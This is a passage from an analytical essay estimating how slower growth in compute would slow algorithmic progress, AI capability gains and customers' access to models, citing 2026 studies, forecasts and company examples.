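which is 26 percent lower. AI would therefore improve about a quarter more slowly, even though compute growth had fallen by two-thirds on the same logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, compute accounts for more of the total and the loss rises to 34 percent.

### If better algorithms need compute too

The calculation so far assumes that researchers would find better algorithms just as quickly with less compute. That is doubtful, because they usually test an idea by training models with and without it. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic research. Their equation is

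d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ,

where *A* is the efficiency of algorithms, *E* is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. A higher β means that ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency as well.

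In the example, compute growth falls to 34 percent of its former rate (0.405 ÷ 1.194). Algorithmic growth falls in proportion, from 1.792 to 0.608, so algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year instead of sixfold. Total growth is then 1.014, 66 percent lower than before. The loss is more than two and a half times as large as when algorithms improve independently.

Between these extremes, research could depend on both compute and labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, counting work done by AI as labor. The table applies those weights to the same example, assuming that research labor had been growing as fast as compute and keeps growing at its earlier rate. The last column shows how long it would take to make another improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 on Ho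 and colleagues' scale.

| Case | Algorithms, growth a year | Effective compute, growth a year | Slowdown | Years to repeat GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing 3.3-fold | 6.0× | 20× | – | 1.1 |
| Compute 1.5-fold, algorithms independent of it | 6.0× | 9.0× | 26% | 1.5 |
| Compute 1.5-fold, algorithms partly dependent | 3.5× | 5.3× | 44% | 2.0 |
| Compute 1.5-fold, algorithms fully dependent | 1.8× | 2.8× | 66% | 3.3 |

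The relationship between training and capability is less stable than the table implies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, measured capability sped up much less.

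### How much do experiments depend on compute?

Some important ideas have taken very little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop techniques in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in language models, took about 6 × 10^20 operations. RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range, took about 1.4 × 10^20. Both are less than a hundred-thousandth of a training run of 10^26 operations. But counting only successful techniques may understate how much compute research needs, because developers also test many ideas that fail.

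Small experiments can also miss the best ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses estimates of how much less compute the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed than its predecessor. The saving was about sixfold in runs of 10^15 operations, 28-fold at 10^17, and perhaps 91-fold at the scale researchers were using when they introduced the transformer in 2017. A team limited to the smallest runs would have badly underestimated the transformer's advantage at larger scales. If many algorithms behave this way, slower growth in the size of training runs would also reduce the benefit of ideas already found.

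The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of progress with limited compute. US export controls restricted its access to advanced chips, but the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took only 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. However, Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's most valuable innovations work best at large scale, so the company might not have found or benefited from them with far less compute.

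Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. He agrees that algorithms' dependence on scale makes this less likely, but thinks the effect is small. He argues that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the results much. He also calls on companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

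Evidence from inside a company is hard to check. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Tadepalli reports its estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration. He argues that Anthropic would also have given its more productive researchers more compute, and that this cuts AI's share to less than half. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

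Partial dependence on compute seems the most plausible of the three cases. Cheap experiments have produced valuable ideas, but companies would hardly spend so much on experiments if they could get the same results without them. The true loss could be larger than 44 percent, because AI systems that do research need compute to run. A shortage would therefore also slow the growth of research labor, which would move the result closer to full dependence.

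### Rationing AI while the best model improves

A shortage of compute can affect customers long before it affects the best model. A company with less compute than it planned for can limit each customer's usage, raise prices, or delay a release while its researchers carry on as before.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of an AI company's compute, with 64 percent used to develop more capable models and 19 percent to serve customers. If this company received 10 percent less compute than it expected and took the whole loss from customers, the compute serving them would fall by more than half. A real company would probably spread the loss more evenly, since customers pay for the research.

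In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs" and would release GPT-4.5 to its highest-paying subscribers first. The model already existed, so the shortage delayed access to it rather than its development.

In 2026 the signs of rationing are mostly in companies' finances. Microsoft still could not meet demand in October, so some customers could not buy all the computing they wanted at the going price. Anthropic avoided some of this by paying extra for short-term computing, while its models kept improving. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's internal index in November, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Anthropic's reasons for not releasing it may be unrelated to compute, but the gap shows that the best model can improve without customers having access to it.

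Agents are especially vulnerable to a compute shortage because they use so much compute per task. Efficiency gains have helped so far. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Limits on use can also lower the quality of the answers customers get, because many models do better when they can use more compute on a problem. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving well beyond the most compute they ever used on a task in training. If an agent has to stop early, even a customer using the best model may get worse results than that model could produce, and a researcher who relies on such agents would make slower progress.

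### Forecasts of a slowdown

EPRI and Epoch AI expect the fourfold annual growth in training compute to end by the 2030s, and Whitfill and colleagues have calculated what an earlier slowdown might do. They used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. At 50 percent reliability, time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If compute growth alone drives this trend, then

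future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth).

On this basis, AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 percent seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute within each family. This supports the link between compute and capability for a fixed algorithm. It doesn't show that better algorithms require more compute, which is the assumption responsible for much of the delay.

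Their forecast could be too pessimistic for other reasons. The theory assumes that AI researchers can't make up for a lack of compute. It also assumes that past growth was steady, whereas Ho and colleagues find that capabilities began improving almost twice as fast around April 2024. That was several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Ho and colleagues think those models probably explain why progress after September 2024 ran slightly ahead of the earlier trend. A similar advance during a compute slowdown could offset some of the loss. OpenAI's projections may also be out of date, because technology companies' investment plans have risen sharply since 2025.

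Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects AI to take over more algorithmic research, which could speed up progress even if training runs barely grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Larsen and Dean, who are also concerned about AI improving itself rapidly, propose limiting work on more capable models to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027. For their example company, that means cutting such research by more than three-quarters. They roughly estimate that the limit would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year, though they are not confident in the details. If so large a cut delays it by only a year, a shortage that just slowed the growth of research compute might cause a shorter delay.

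A slowdown in the growth of the world's compute might also take time to affect the leading developers, because they could increase their share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If world compute grew 1.5-fold a year and OpenAI doubled its share over two years, its own compute would still grow 2.1-fold a year. But OpenAI could double a 12 percent share only about three times before it had all the world's compute, and its rivals would also be trying to increase their shares.
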